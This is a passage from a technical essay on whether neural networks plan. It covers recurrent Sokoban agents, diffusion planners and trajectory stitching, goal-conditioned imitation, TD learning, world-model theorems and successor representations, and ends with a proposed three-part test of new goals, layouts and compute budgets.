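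A recurrent network relaxes the limit on depth by reusing its layers. The Sokoban network runs nine layers per move and keeps its memory between moves, so it can perform 270 layers of computation in sequence over a 30-move level. In Guez and colleagues' comparison, a network with nine different layers, each used once per move, learned more slowly at first than one with three layers used three times, but ended up about as good. A single layer used nine times did worse. Both alternatives kept their memory between moves, so the comparison doesn't show how a network without recurrence would perform. Guez and colleagues also trained a large network without recurrence, which solved 96% of levels, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a similar one.

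More time doesn't always lead to a longer plan. The Sokoban network solved zigzag levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 on, however long Taufeeque and colleagues let it run. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces such failures to activations that fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the kernels that update the memory by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25×25, but on very large levels, stronger kernels sometimes made the plan chaotic.

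Repeated denoising also adds depth. Running DiffuSearch's eight layers twenty times makes 160 layers in sequence, but a fixed number of runs only multiplies the depth by a constant. The theorem therefore still applies unless the number of runs grows with the size of the problem.

The loop also passes on less information than the Sokoban network's memory does. Each run of a denoiser discards its activations, and the next run receives only the draft. The draft has places for moves and states, but none for scores or for routes already tried and rejected. The usual training also does little to teach the denoiser to store intermediate work in the draft, because it uses correct plans with noise added and never the denoiser's own intermediate work. This may partly explain why extra denoising steps add so little in DiffuSearch and why video models settle on a route early in most small mazes.

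Training through the loop could change that. The Sokoban network's reward depends on the move it makes after all three rounds, so training can shape the first round to prepare for the third. Marino and colleagues similarly trained their inference network over 16 successive updates. A diffusion planner trained this way, with some spare entries in its array, would have the time and space to compare routes across its runs.

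## Can conditional samplers reach goals they were not trained on?

Testing a sampler on new goals seems like a good way to detect a stored mapping, because the courier table has no entry for a destination outside its records. But goals can be new in several ways, and some kinds are much harder to reach than others.

A request can differ from the training trips in several ways. The goal state may be new, such as an address that no recorded trip visited. If the records contain trips to nearby addresses, the network may only have to interpolate. The start and the goal may both be familiar but never have occurred in the same trip. The goal may be further away than any training trip went. Or the user may want a different quality in the trip, such as low fuel consumption, which amounts to a new reward. These cases overlap in practice, since a start and a goal that are further apart than any recorded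 trip are also a new pair.

### A crossroads

New pairs are the easiest kind to analyze. Suppose the records contain only two routes, West–Centre–East and North–Centre–South, in equal numbers, and someone asks for a trip from West to South.

One model stores whole routes and gives each a probability of 0.5. No stored route starts in the West and ends in the South, so conditioning on a request for such a route divides zero by zero and leaves the posterior undefined. A rejection sampler drawing from this model would reject every sample and run forever.

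Another model stores single steps. From West, the next place is always Centre. From Centre, it is East or South with equal probability. Starting from West, the model gives the path West–Centre–South a probability of 0.5, and conditioning on arrival at South raises that to 1.

Both models use the same conditioning rule. They differ only in how they break up the probability of a route, and this determines whether the request has an answer.

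The step model achieves this by describing the records less accurately. It assigns half of its probability to trips that turn at Centre, though no courier ever turned there. The new route is useful if nobody needed to turn there, but the plan will fail if a barrier blocks the turn, and the records look the same in both cases.

The result also depends on what counts as a state. A cyclist who crosses Centre at full speed can't turn there. If the records include speed and direction, "Centre, heading east" and "Centre, heading south" are different states, so the two routes no longer meet and the step model also gives the request a probability of zero.

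### How a denoiser can join familiar pieces

A diffusion planner generates all of a trajectory together, which makes it look like the model of whole routes. With perfect training, it would be one. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from this problem for images. Given a draft x and training examples τ₁, τ₂, …, the best possible prediction of the finished sample is a weighted average of the examples:

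Σⱼ wⱼ τⱼ, with wⱼ ∝ exp( −‖x − τⱼ‖² / 2σ² )

Here σ is the noise level and ‖x − τⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and τⱼ. The full version also shrinks the examples as the noise grows. The nearest example gets the most weight, so the draft moves towards it, which increases its weight further. The sampler eventually produces an exact copy of a training example.

A diffusion model that produces anything new must therefore have failed to learn the best prediction. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this failure to two properties of convolutional networks, which compute each output from nearby inputs only and apply the same weights at every position.

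The window is what helps at the crossroads. Put Centre at (0, 0) and record five points per trip:

| Trip | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West to East (training) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| North to South (training) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |
| West to South (wanted) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −2) |

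Suppose the draft is already the wanted route. Its squared distance from each training trip is 10, so a denoiser that compares whole trips weights the trips equally. For point 2, it predicts the average of (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which is off the road, so it makes a correct plan worse.

A local denoiser that compares only a point and its two neighbors keeps the plan. Around point 2, the draft matches the West–East trip exactly and has a squared distance of 10 from the North–South trip. With σ = 1, the West–East trip gets 99.3% of the weight, and the prediction stays within about 0.01 of (−1, 0). The prediction for point 4 follows the North–South trip in the same way. Around point 3, the two trips match equally well, but both put that point at Centre, so the prediction stays there.

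Using the same weights at every position lets the network reuse a piece of a training example in a new position. In an image, a patch from one corner can appear in another. In a plan, a turn that always came at step 3 in training could come at step 20. Without the limited window, sharing weights would only produce shifted copies of training examples.

Kamb and Ganguli used the theory to predict the individual images that trained networks make from given noise, after fitting only the window size at each noise level. Their predictions had a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 (1 is a perfect match) for the best convolutional network on each of four image collections, and about 0.77 for a network that also had attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. The theory also explains why diffusion models sometimes draw people with too many limbs, since every patch can look right even when the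 whole image is wrong.

*Diffuser*'s denoiser is convolutional along the time axis, so similar reasoning should apply to it, although the theory's tests were all on images. Janner and colleagues trained it only on straight paths, and it produced V-shaped plans by switching from one line to another where they crossed. They show this in a picture without a success rate, so the picture doesn't show how reliably the model joins paths.

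### Measuring the joins on a robot arm

O'Mahoney, Yu and Havoutis (2025) measure this ability, which they call stitching, in *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*. They trained a planner on recordings of a simulated robot arm moving between opposite ends of a cross, then tested whether it could join pairs of ends that no recording had connected.

The experiments compared a U-Net, a convolutional network, with a transformer, whose attention connects every time step with every other. They also tested two ways of giving the network the start and goal. Inpainting fixes them as the ends of the plan, while direct conditioning gives them to the whole network as an extra input during training. The table gives the stitching error, which measures how badly the plan fails to meet its two fixed ends.

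| Network | Inpainting | Direct conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Transformer | 0.30 | 1.73 |

The error increased four- to sixfold with direct conditioning and roughly doubled with the transformer. O'Mahoney and colleagues argue that a network given both endpoints in training learns to reproduce the whole path between them, so it has no suitable path to reproduce for a new pair of endpoints.

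Locality doesn't explain everything. With inpainting, the transformer did better than the directly conditioned U-Net, even though every step of its plan can attend to both ends. Restricting its attention to adjacent time steps should have helped, but when the researchers tried this, the method didn't work.

The local U-Net also needed noisy training data. Its error was 0.16 when it was trained on recordings with random noise added separately to each joint's motor commands. The error was 0.81 without the noise, 0.54 with random starts and goals instead, and 1.62 when the same random value was applied to all the joints. The paper's explanation is that even where two trips cross, the joints may move in a pattern that identifies the trip, and independent noise breaks up that pattern. The noise also made the plans jerky, so they had to be smoothed before running on a real arm.

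The error says nothing about the middle of the plan, which might still be impossible for the arm to follow.

### Why imitation fails on new pairs

Goal-conditioned imitation, which trains a one-pass policy to repeat the actions that led to a goal, has the same difficulty. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) compares two distributions of start–goal pairs. The training pairs come from individual recorded trips. The test pairs come from an imaginary traveler who, at every place, picks each action as often as the recorded travelers did there, regardless of where they came from. This traveler visits each place as often as the recorded travelers do overall, but sometimes goes from West to South, a pair that no amount of extra data from the recorded travelers would add to the training set.

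A policy trained on the crossroads could learn at least two rules for the missing pair:

- At West, head for Centre, whatever the goal.
- If the goal is South, go south, wherever you are.

Both rules fit every recorded trip, but only the one that ignores the goal solves the new problem. The one that ignores the position leaves the courier in the West, trying to go south where there is no road.

Ghugare and colleagues saw both in a five-state problem of nearly this form. They trained ten Decision Transformers from different random starting weights. Three learned to ignore the goal and succeeded, while the other seven learned to ignore the position and failed. When they changed the recordings so that the right first move depended on the goal, all ten failed. In another small problem, all ten succeeded at first, but none did after a similar change. Getting a new pair right can evidently depend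 on which shortcut the data happened to allow.

They also found that many earlier tests of stitching barely measured it. In the mazes from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behavior, most of the start–goal pairs in the test already occurred in training, although the mazes were meant to require joining trips. The recorded agent also tended to move in a direction that depended mainly on its position, which makes shortcuts easier to learn. Maze2D, where *Diffuser* scored highly, is part of the same collection, so those scores are weak evidence that it can handle new start–goal pairs.

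Ghugare and colleagues ran a stricter test in which they confined each data-collecting controller to one region of a maze. Neighboring regions overlapped slightly, and the test goals lay in a different region from the start. Decision Transformer did badly, as did RvS, the small network that had matched it on walking tasks. Neither ten times more data nor extra layers helped Decision Transformer much.

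### Adding the missing pairs to the data

Their remedy changes the training examples and leaves the network alone:

1. Take a state and action from one trip, with a later state of that trip as the goal.
2. Find another trip that passes close to this goal.
3. Replace the goal with a later state from that other trip.

At the crossroads, the original example might be "at West, head east to reach Centre". The North–South trip also passes Centre and later reaches South, so the program adds "at West, head east to reach South", which gives the policy an example of the missing pair. Ghugare and colleagues changed half of the training examples this way, which improved RvS in five of six mazes. Across ten environments, the method raised success by a factor of up to 2.5.

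The method needs a way to tell which states are close. The paper groups states by straight-line distance, which would put the two sides of a thin wall in the same group. This worked surprisingly well even on images, but it isn't guaranteed to work there. Each replacement also joins only two trips.

*State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners* (Lee and Choi, 2025) joins recorded segments into longer trajectories. Lee and Choi first train a network to estimate how many steps separate two states, so that the two sides of a wall count as far apart. To extend a trajectory, their program repeatedly searches for recorded segments that start near its current end. It picks the segment that makes the most progress in a randomly chosen direction and reaches the least explored area, and a diffusion model smooths the join. A planner trained on these trajectories encounters fewer new pairs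 of start and goal, because the search program joined the segments before training.

### Plans longer than any training trip

Joining can also happen during sampling. Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, train a denoiser, *CompDiffuser*, on short pieces τ₁ to τ_K that overlap at their ends. It treats a long plan as a chain:

p(τ | start, goal) ∝ p(τ₁ | start, τ₂) · p(τ₂ | τ₁, τ₃) ⋯ p(τ_K | τ_K₋₁, goal)

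Each piece depends only on its neighbors, so the whole plan can be new as long as every piece resembles the training data. This is the same idea as the step model, but with pieces of road instead of single steps. During sampling, the denoiser works on all the pieces at once and takes the overlapping parts of each piece's neighbors as input, so information from the start and the goal can spread along the chain before any piece is final. A program then blends the overlaps into one trajectory.

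On the three point-mass mazes of Ghugare and colleagues, *CompDiffuser* succeeded in every trial. *Decision Diffuser*, which generates the whole route with one model, succeeded in 0%, 30% and 0% of trials, much worse than expected from its nearly straight route from A to C through B.

The OGBench benchmark also tests distance, with training trips that cover at most four blocks of a maze and test routes that cover up to 30. The next table compares *CompDiffuser* with Hierarchical Diffuser, another diffusion planner, before and after Lee and Choi extended the latter's training data.

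| Planner | Point, medium | Point, large | Point, giant | Four-legged robot, giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Diffuser | 24% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| *CompDiffuser* | 100% | 100% | 68% | 65% |
| Hierarchical Diffuser, extended data | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |

Joining the short pieces before training gave the best results here, but it requires building a new dataset and retraining. *CompDiffuser* trains only on the short pieces, but the user has to choose how many to chain. In the giant point maze, nine or ten worked best. With more, the plan went back and forth, using up the extra steps.

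Some of its success also comes from replanning when the robot strays from its route. Without replanning, the success rate for the four-legged robot in the giant maze falls from 65% to 27%.

Success also falls sharply as the plan includes more detail. The 65% is for plans that contain only the robot's position on the map, with a separate network to move the legs. Success fell to 41% when Luo and colleagues added the joint positions to the plan, and to 28% when they also added the joint velocities. They suggest that such trajectories are harder to model. Another likely reason is that two trips through the same junction rarely have the legs in the same position, so trips share states less often when each state includes more detail. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an ant on a sheet of paper,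 which often crosses its own path, and a fly in a room, which rarely does.

Work from 2026 concentrates on errors that arise where pieces of a plan are joined. Mishra and colleagues extend four-second pieces into ten-second plans, and their program for discarding bad combinations outperforms *CompDiffuser* without a denoiser trained specially for the overlaps. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) identifies the averaging of incompatible routes as the main way composed plans fail. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) attributes failures to the rule that combines the pieces' updates where they overlap, and argues that a better rule could reduce the need for repeated resampling. If so, part of the outside search only compensates for a faulty rule for combining predictions.

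### Does stitching need temporal-difference learning?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a form of dynamic programming, is an older reinforcement learning method that can join trips. It passes value estimates back from each state to the one before. If Centre is a good place for someone going to South, then West, the state before Centre, becomes a good place too, even though no trip connected West with South. Monte Carlo methods learn each value from what happened later in the same trip, so the usual view is that they can't stitch trips together.

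Bortkiewicz and colleagues challenged this view in a grid where an agent picks up boxes and carries them to targets. In one test, the agent learned to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a TD method was nearly perfect, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the TD method failed every time. The agent sometimes carried one box onward before the others had reached the intermediate quarter, which produced arrangements it had never seen in training.

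In a second test, the agent trained with one of three boxes already on its target, and later had to place all three. Here most of the Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well as TD methods. A larger value network reduced the gap between training and test for both kinds of method, and had a larger effect than the choice between Monte Carlo and TD.

This result weakens the usual view, but it doesn't contradict what Ghugare and colleagues found. Their policies imitated a fixed set of recordings, whereas these agents learned values and gathered 500 million moves of their own. While exploring, the agents may sometimes have moved the box that was already in place, so they may have occasionally encountered the supposedly missing combination during training.

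When trained on fixed recordings, the same type of Monte Carlo method can do very badly in one test and quite well in another. Contrastive reinforcement learning, which was also used in the box experiments, scored 0% in all three OGBench point mazes in Lee and Choi's comparison. But Luo and colleagues report that it solved 71% of trials with a simulated humanoid in the medium maze, compared with 12% for a TD method called GCIQL.

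*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence for TD. Its generative model takes a state and an action and produces a state that might follow some time later. In the TD version, the training target is either the next recorded state or a state the model itself generates from that state. At the crossroads, the model first learns that Centre can lead to South, and then that West can too. A policy trained by imitation receives these generated states as additional goals.

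In four point mazes, this raised the policy's average success rate from 31% to 79%. The Monte Carlo version, which learns only from later states of the same trip, reached 37%, and the clustering method of Ghugare and colleagues reached 50%. In the giant maze, which requires many joins, the TD version succeeded 54% of the time, while the Monte Carlo version never did.

The method also works on tasks in which a robot arm moves several cubes or presses several buttons. An imitation policy trained on long recordings succeeded 44% of the time. When each recording contained only one placement or button press, its success rate fell to 13%, and the generated goals raised it to 52%. The improvement on images was smaller, from 29% to 56%, and a conventional method that learns values reached 69%.

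TD learning therefore seems important when a one-pass policy has to learn many joins from a fixed set of short trips. It isn't necessary for stitching in general, since *CompDiffuser* connects short pieces without learning a value function.

### New rewards

A new reward changes only h, so it can't make a route possible if its prior probability is zero. At the crossroads, no reward for arriving in the South, however large, would make the whole-route model go there from the West. Even a small reward could make the step model take that trip more often, because the model already gives it half of the probability.

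Janner and colleagues tested new objectives with their three block-stacking tasks, where a score of 100 means a perfectly executed stack:

| Task | *Diffuser* | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Build any tower | 58.7 | 24.4 |
| Stack blocks in a given order | 45.6 | 0.0 |
| Match a new arrangement | 58.9 | 0.0 |

A goal-conditioned version of CQL, the value-learning method, was trained for the last two tasks but still scored zero. *Diffuser*'s guides for those tasks favored the requested final arrangement and contact between the arm and the block.

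Reaching a new return can also require combining behaviors in a new way. Ghugare and colleagues recorded two controllers that each fetched a different key for a reward of 1, then asked a return-conditioned policy for a return of 2, which no recorded trajectory had earned. To succeed, the policy has to fetch both keys. Adding goals or returns from other trajectories helped in most of their image-based tasks.

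Avoiding obstacles is another kind of new objective. O'Mahoney and colleagues trained their planner on nearly straight arm movements, then placed a sphere in the way at test time and added a guide that penalized collisions. An earlier diffusion planner could barely get around a 3 cm sphere, while theirs avoided obstacles up to four times as large. After making a first plan, their planner added noise to it, cut it in half and denoised each half separately with the midpoint fixed. This extra step accounted for part of the improvement, because the guide could be stronger before the plan began to include movements that the arm couldn't make.

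## Does reaching a new goal prove that a model plans?

Some planners can reach goals that did not occur in their training data, and there is a strong argument that these models do plan. A town with 1,000 addresses has about a million pairs of start and destination. An errand with five stops in a fixed order has 1,000⁵ versions, or a million billion, which is too many for any training set or table. If someone picks errands at random after training has ended and the network completes most of them, it can't have stored all the answers, and luck can't explain the result. It must have worked out each route from the errand, and planning means working out a route from a goal.

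The argument is sound up to its last step. The network must compute something from the goal, but that computation need not involve generating or comparing routes. Nor does failing to reach a new goal prove that a system doesn't plan, because a system can compare thousands of routes and still fail if its model of the world is wrong.

### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must encode a model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, fixed rules and at least two actions, and that the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of subgoals to achieve in order, or a choice between such lists, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal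 up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An experimenter who knows nothing but the agent's choices can then compute an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a drawbridge is passable 30% of the time. The experimenter asks the agent to try it 100 times and to bet, with its first move, on either "at most k crossings" or "more than k crossings". A good agent bets on the more likely outcome, so it chooses "more" when k is 29 and "at most" when k is 30. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.3. For goals of depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.07. At depth 10,001, this bound is ten times smaller.

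This result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for the next step may reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The method's average error was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state, to settings with more randomness and to less capable agents.

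Richens and colleagues point out, however, that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. The theorem applies to any architecture, including an impossibly large table that lists the right move for every situation and every goal. An experimenter could recover the drawbridge's 30% from that table with the same either-or questions, even though looking up a move involves no comparison of options. The theorem limits how ignorant a capable agent can be, but it doesn't show whether the agent works out good moves as it acts or learned them in training.

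### Reaching distant goals without searching for a route

A system can even reach distant new goals by repeating a very simple rule. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study policies based on a learned distance d(s, g), which estimates how hard it is to get from state s to goal g. The distance can be different in the two directions, as it is on a one-way street. For every possible waypoint w, it must obey the triangle inequality:

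d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

Some network architectures guarantee this inequality before any training. At the crossroads from the last section, no courier ever drove from West to South. Suppose that West to Centre takes 2 minutes and Centre to South takes another 2. A network with the right distances for these two trips can't assign West to South a distance of more than 4 minutes, even though it never joins the trips together.

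The policy then picks the action a that leaves the smallest remaining distance:

π(s, g) = argmin over a of d(s, a, g)

Myers and colleagues call a policy "planning invariant" if it takes the same action whether it is given a distant goal or a good waypoint toward that goal. Such a policy gains nothing from an outside planner that feeds it waypoints.

The proof extends competence on near goals to far ones by repeated doubling. Suppose the policy takes a shortest route to every goal less than 10 moves away, wherever it starts. A goal less than 20 moves away has a waypoint on the shortest route that is less than 10 moves from both ends. The policy takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint, so its first move is right. The same reasoning applies after each move, so the policy takes a shortest route to every goal less than 20 moves away. Repeating the argument doubles the range each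 time, and seven doublings extend it from 10 moves to 1,280.

The proof assumes that the model can reach nearby goals everywhere, including in regions that only long routes pass through. It also assumes that the learned distances aren't too short. The triangle inequality only sets an upper limit on the distance between two places, so a learned distance could satisfy it and still put two far-apart places close together. The proof rules this out by using waypoints for which the distance from the start to the waypoint plus the distance from the waypoint to the goal exactly equals the distance from the start to the goal.

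This policy counts as searching only under a loose definition of the word. It compares the available actions by a score, but it looks only one move ahead and never represents the rest of the route. A second network could learn to output the best action directly, which would remove even that comparison. The hard part of the problem, learning how far apart distant places are, is done before the query arrives.

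In the simplest experiment, Myers and colleagues recorded short trips in a small grid and stored the average travel time between every pair of places. A policy that followed these raw times did much worse on distant goals than on near ones. They then replaced the time from each start s to each goal g with the shortest total through any waypoint w, d(s, w) + d(w, g), and repeated this until nothing changed. With the corrected times, the policy was nearly as successful on distant goals as on near ones. The correction is a search much like Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and it finished before the policy made its first move.

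Neural networks achieve this only approximately. Myers and colleagues measure the share of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance to the goal doubles. On the simple navigation task, a network built around the triangle inequality kept about 80%, and networks that used straight-line distance between learned representations kept about 50%. At those rates, three doublings would leave the first network with about half of its original success rate and the others with about an eighth. They then trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 meters away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods transferred part of their skill, but none transferred all of it. In a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, the network with the triangle inequality again generalized better than a standard one.

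The experiments also included a policy that moves at random. It is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores its goal, and therefore any waypoints, but it often fails even on near goals. So a policy that isn't helped by waypoints from an outside planner does not necessarily have a planner inside.

Plain imitation can benefit from the same idea. In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-pass policy to copy recorded actions and also to predict its own representation of later states. This tends to give South and Centre similar representations if trips through Centre often continue to South. A policy at West that has only learned to head for Centre can then make the right first move when its goal is South. On the OGBench tasks, which require joining recorded trips, this policy did better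 on average than the other methods in the comparison, without planning, generating new trajectories or learning the value of actions.

### A search that fails on new goals

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that clearly search for a plan. Each combines a learned world model with the cross-entropy method, the external search that *LePlanner* was built to replace. The search uses the same settings, 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, so it compares 9,000 sequences of moves for every plan. It scores each sequence by how far from the goal the world model predicts it will end.

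The world models were trained on recordings of experts doing four tasks: walking between two rooms, pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting a peg and moving a cube. Nam and colleagues then set eight new tasks in the same four environments. In Avoid-T, for instance, the agent must move to a corner without touching the block.

Each new task was meant to combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way, so every variable was checked separately, such as the agent's position, the angle of the block or a motor command. At least 99% of a variable's values in the new task had to lie within the training range, except for angles, which wrap around and so have no minimum or maximum. Two more checks measured how far a value was from the average and how common similar values were in the training data. Each had a limit that 99% of the training values met, and at least 95% of the new values had to meet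 both limits. All eight tasks passed, although they combined values in ways that were rare in training, such as being far from the block while moving away from it.

The table gives success rates for two world models that work from camera images and the range of rates for three that received the true positions and angles. Those three succeeded in every trial of the remaining new task, a different route through the two rooms.

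| Task | LeWorldModel (images) | Sensorimotor World Model (images) | True-state models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the T into place (training task) | 85% | 85% | 89–93% |
| Avoid the T | 27% | 85% | 99–100% |
| Stack the T crosswise on its target | 46% | 32% | 54–71% |
| Push the T away from its target | 57% | 51% | 76–81% |
| Insert the peg (training task) | 27% | 70% | 71–74% |
| Avoid the peg | 28% | 74% | 81–92% |
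| Extract the peg | 6% | 24% | 17–25% |
| Move the cube (training task) | 31% | 73% | 21–30% |
| Move the hand without the cube | 7% | 75% | 58–95% |
| Grip the cube diagonally | 27% | 52% | 11–19% |

Given the true state, the planner did at least as well on new tasks that only involve free movement as on the training tasks. It did worse on every new task that involves handling an object, with the largest drop when it had to pull out a peg instead of inserting one.

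Nam and colleagues describe how expert recordings can produce such failures. An expert who is far from the block always moves towards it. A model can therefore predict every recorded step correctly while ignoring the action, simply by always predicting a move towards the block. If π(s) is the expert's action in state s and T is the true rule for the next state, the shortcut is

T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s)) for every action a

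This model has no error on the training data, but it is useless for planning, which requires predicting what other actions would do. To look for the shortcut, Nam and colleagues gave one of the image models different actions in the same states and measured how much its internal representation changed. The representation changed less in regions where the experts nearly always did the same thing. The shortcut can't be the whole explanation, though. The true-state models learned from the same experts and had almost no trouble avoiding the T, so LeWorldModel's failure there must be due in large part to how it represents unfamiliar images.

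For the tasks with contact, prediction errors are the most likely cause of failure. With the true state, these errors were often 10 to 1,000 times as large as on the training task. But the search may also have contributed, since fewer sequences of moves succeed when a robot must handle an object, and the program could plan at most twice per trial. An experimenter could separate these causes by running the same search with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, since any remaining failures would come from the search.

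Whatever caused the failure, the program had proposed, scored and chosen among thousands of plans, so a system can search and still fail on a new goal. A network with an internal search could fail in the same way if its internal predictions were wrong, and an experimenter would have no program to read.

### Changing the reward and changing the layout

Psychologists who study animal learning have faced a similar problem for decades. A rat that runs straight to the food may be following a habit or working out a route. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated two experiments that go back to the psychologist Edward Tolman. In the latent learning experiment, the animal explores a maze without food and then finds out where the food is. In the detour experiment, it learns the shortest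 route to the food, and then a barrier blocks that route. In both, the experimenter puts the animal down next to the change, so that it never walks there from the usual start. The test is whether the animal's first choice at the start is right.

According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers traditionally took success after either kind of change as a sign that the learner uses a model of its environment. But there is an intermediate kind of learner that passes one test and fails the other. It stores a predictive map, called the successor representation, which lists how often each state tends to follow each other state:

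M(s, s′) = expected number of future visits to s′ from s, with a visit t steps ahead counting γᵗ

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later visits count less. The value of a state is then a simple sum over the places that usually follow it:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward at s′. This takes one multiplication and addition per state, with no simulated routes.

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested people with sequences of pictures whose values are simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose picture A leads to B and then C, which gives a reward of 10, while D leads to E and then F, which gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the successor representation stores 0.81 discounted visits to C from A, and 0.81 to F from D. A is therefore worth 8.1 and D is worth 0.81.

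The experimenter then changes either the rewards or the transitions and shows the learner only the ends of the sequences, starting from B and E. If C and F swap rewards, the stored visits are still right. Multiplying them by the new rewards gives 0.81 for A and 8.1 for D, so the learner correctly switches to D. If instead B now leads to F and E leads to C, D is again the better start, but the learner keeps choosing A. It has not gone through the new sequence from A, so its map still lists visits to C after A.

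| Change | Best start | Learner with stored values | Learner with a cached map | Learner that replans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | A | A | A |
| Payments swapped | D | A | D | D |
| Sequence swapped | D | A | A | D |

The 58 participants in this experiment adapted to both changes, but more to the new payments than to the new sequences, and they took longer to answer after the sequences changed. Momennejad and colleagues explain this by a mixture of a cached map and slower replanning. Another possibility is that people plan with a full model but learn about payments faster than about sequences. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which used similar tasks, simulated such a learner as an alternative. An experimenter should therefore check that the subject has learned the change itself before testing what the subject infers from it.

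A cached map can also fail on a new reward. In another simulation, Russek and colleagues trained an agent to walk to one reward from two starts, then put a larger reward in a corner it had learned to avoid. The map, built from the agent's habits, contained almost no future visits to that corner, so the agent kept going to the smaller reward. A fair test of new goals should include some goals off the usual routes.

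The learned distance of Myers and colleagues is closely related to this map because both are defined from the same discounted visits. The distance assumes the best possible behavior instead of the usual behavior, which removes the problem with habits. But it still summarizes long stretches of the environment in one number, which is out of date if a bridge closes.

Conditional samplers have the same weakness. A new destination changes only h, the function that scores a trajectory, and *Diffuser* could switch destinations in a maze without retraining. A newly closed door makes the prior p wrong, because the denoiser's weights still give a high probability to routes through it. The user can add to h a guide that penalizes plans for crossing the door, much as O'Mahoney and colleagues did with an obstacle for their robot arm. The sampler may then find a detour, but an outside program has supplied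 the information about the door and helped steer the plan around it.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compare it with an earlier result on agents that can adapt to changed environments, and conclude that adapting to changes requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. Suppose a pump in a factory always stops when a warning light comes on. An agent can reach every goal in the factory without knowing which event causes the other, but it needs to know this once someone removes the light.

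### When does the computation happen?

A learner that fails the detour test may pass it if given time to replay past moves. Russek and colleagues let their simulated agent store its moves and replay them between decisions to update its map. With 10,000 replayed moves, it found the larger reward in the neglected corner, and with enough replay it also passed the detour test. With too little replay, it passed only the latent learning task. An older method that uses replay to update stored values, without a map, failed all three tasks when replay was short. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* tested in 24 people whether such replay helps them connect separate memories before a decision.

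A correct detour therefore doesn't show that the system searched after it was asked the question. It could have searched earlier, during a pause or, in a neural network, during a few rounds of further training on the new layout. The experimenter has to control how much computation the system can do at each stage. This also applies to networks that keep a memory between moves, such as the Sokoban network, which solved more levels when it had extra time at the start.

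### A test with three separate changes

The best way to use new goals is to combine them with these other changes. For a conditional sampler in mazes, the test could run as follows:

1. Train the system on many mazes, with a map of the maze as part of each query. Include closed doors, so that the system can learn what they mean. Then freeze the weights and clear any memory between queries.
2. Change only the goal. Compare familiar and new pairs of start and goal with equally long routes, including goals that training routes rarely visited.
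3. Change only the layout. Close one distant door on the map so that the best first move changes.
4. Repeat both with different computing budgets, such as more recurrent rounds, more denoising steps or more candidates.
5. Change the goal and the layout together.

The query has to include the map because a frozen network has no other source of information about a closed door. Without the map, even a perfect internal planner would choose a route through that door. The test should use combinations of closed door and goal that never occurred in training, since otherwise the network could have stored the detour.

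Step 3 also needs a control. Suppose the route to the left takes 10 moves and the route to the right takes 14. Closing a door eight moves along the left route makes right the better first move. In the control, the experimenter closes a door equally far away on the left, but in a dead-end side passage, so left is still better. If a network changes its first move in 90% of the cases where the door blocks the route and 85% of the cases where it doesn't, it has mainly learned to avoid the side with a closed door. If the second figure is 5% instead, the network has used the fact that the door blocks the route.

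| System | New goal | Changed layout | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored mapping | Fails unless the goal resembles trained ones | Keeps the old route | No improvement |
| Cached map | Succeeds, except perhaps off the usual routes | Keeps the old route | No improvement |
| Internal search | Succeeds if its internal model is right | Finds the detour if its internal model is right | Improves, most on long detours |
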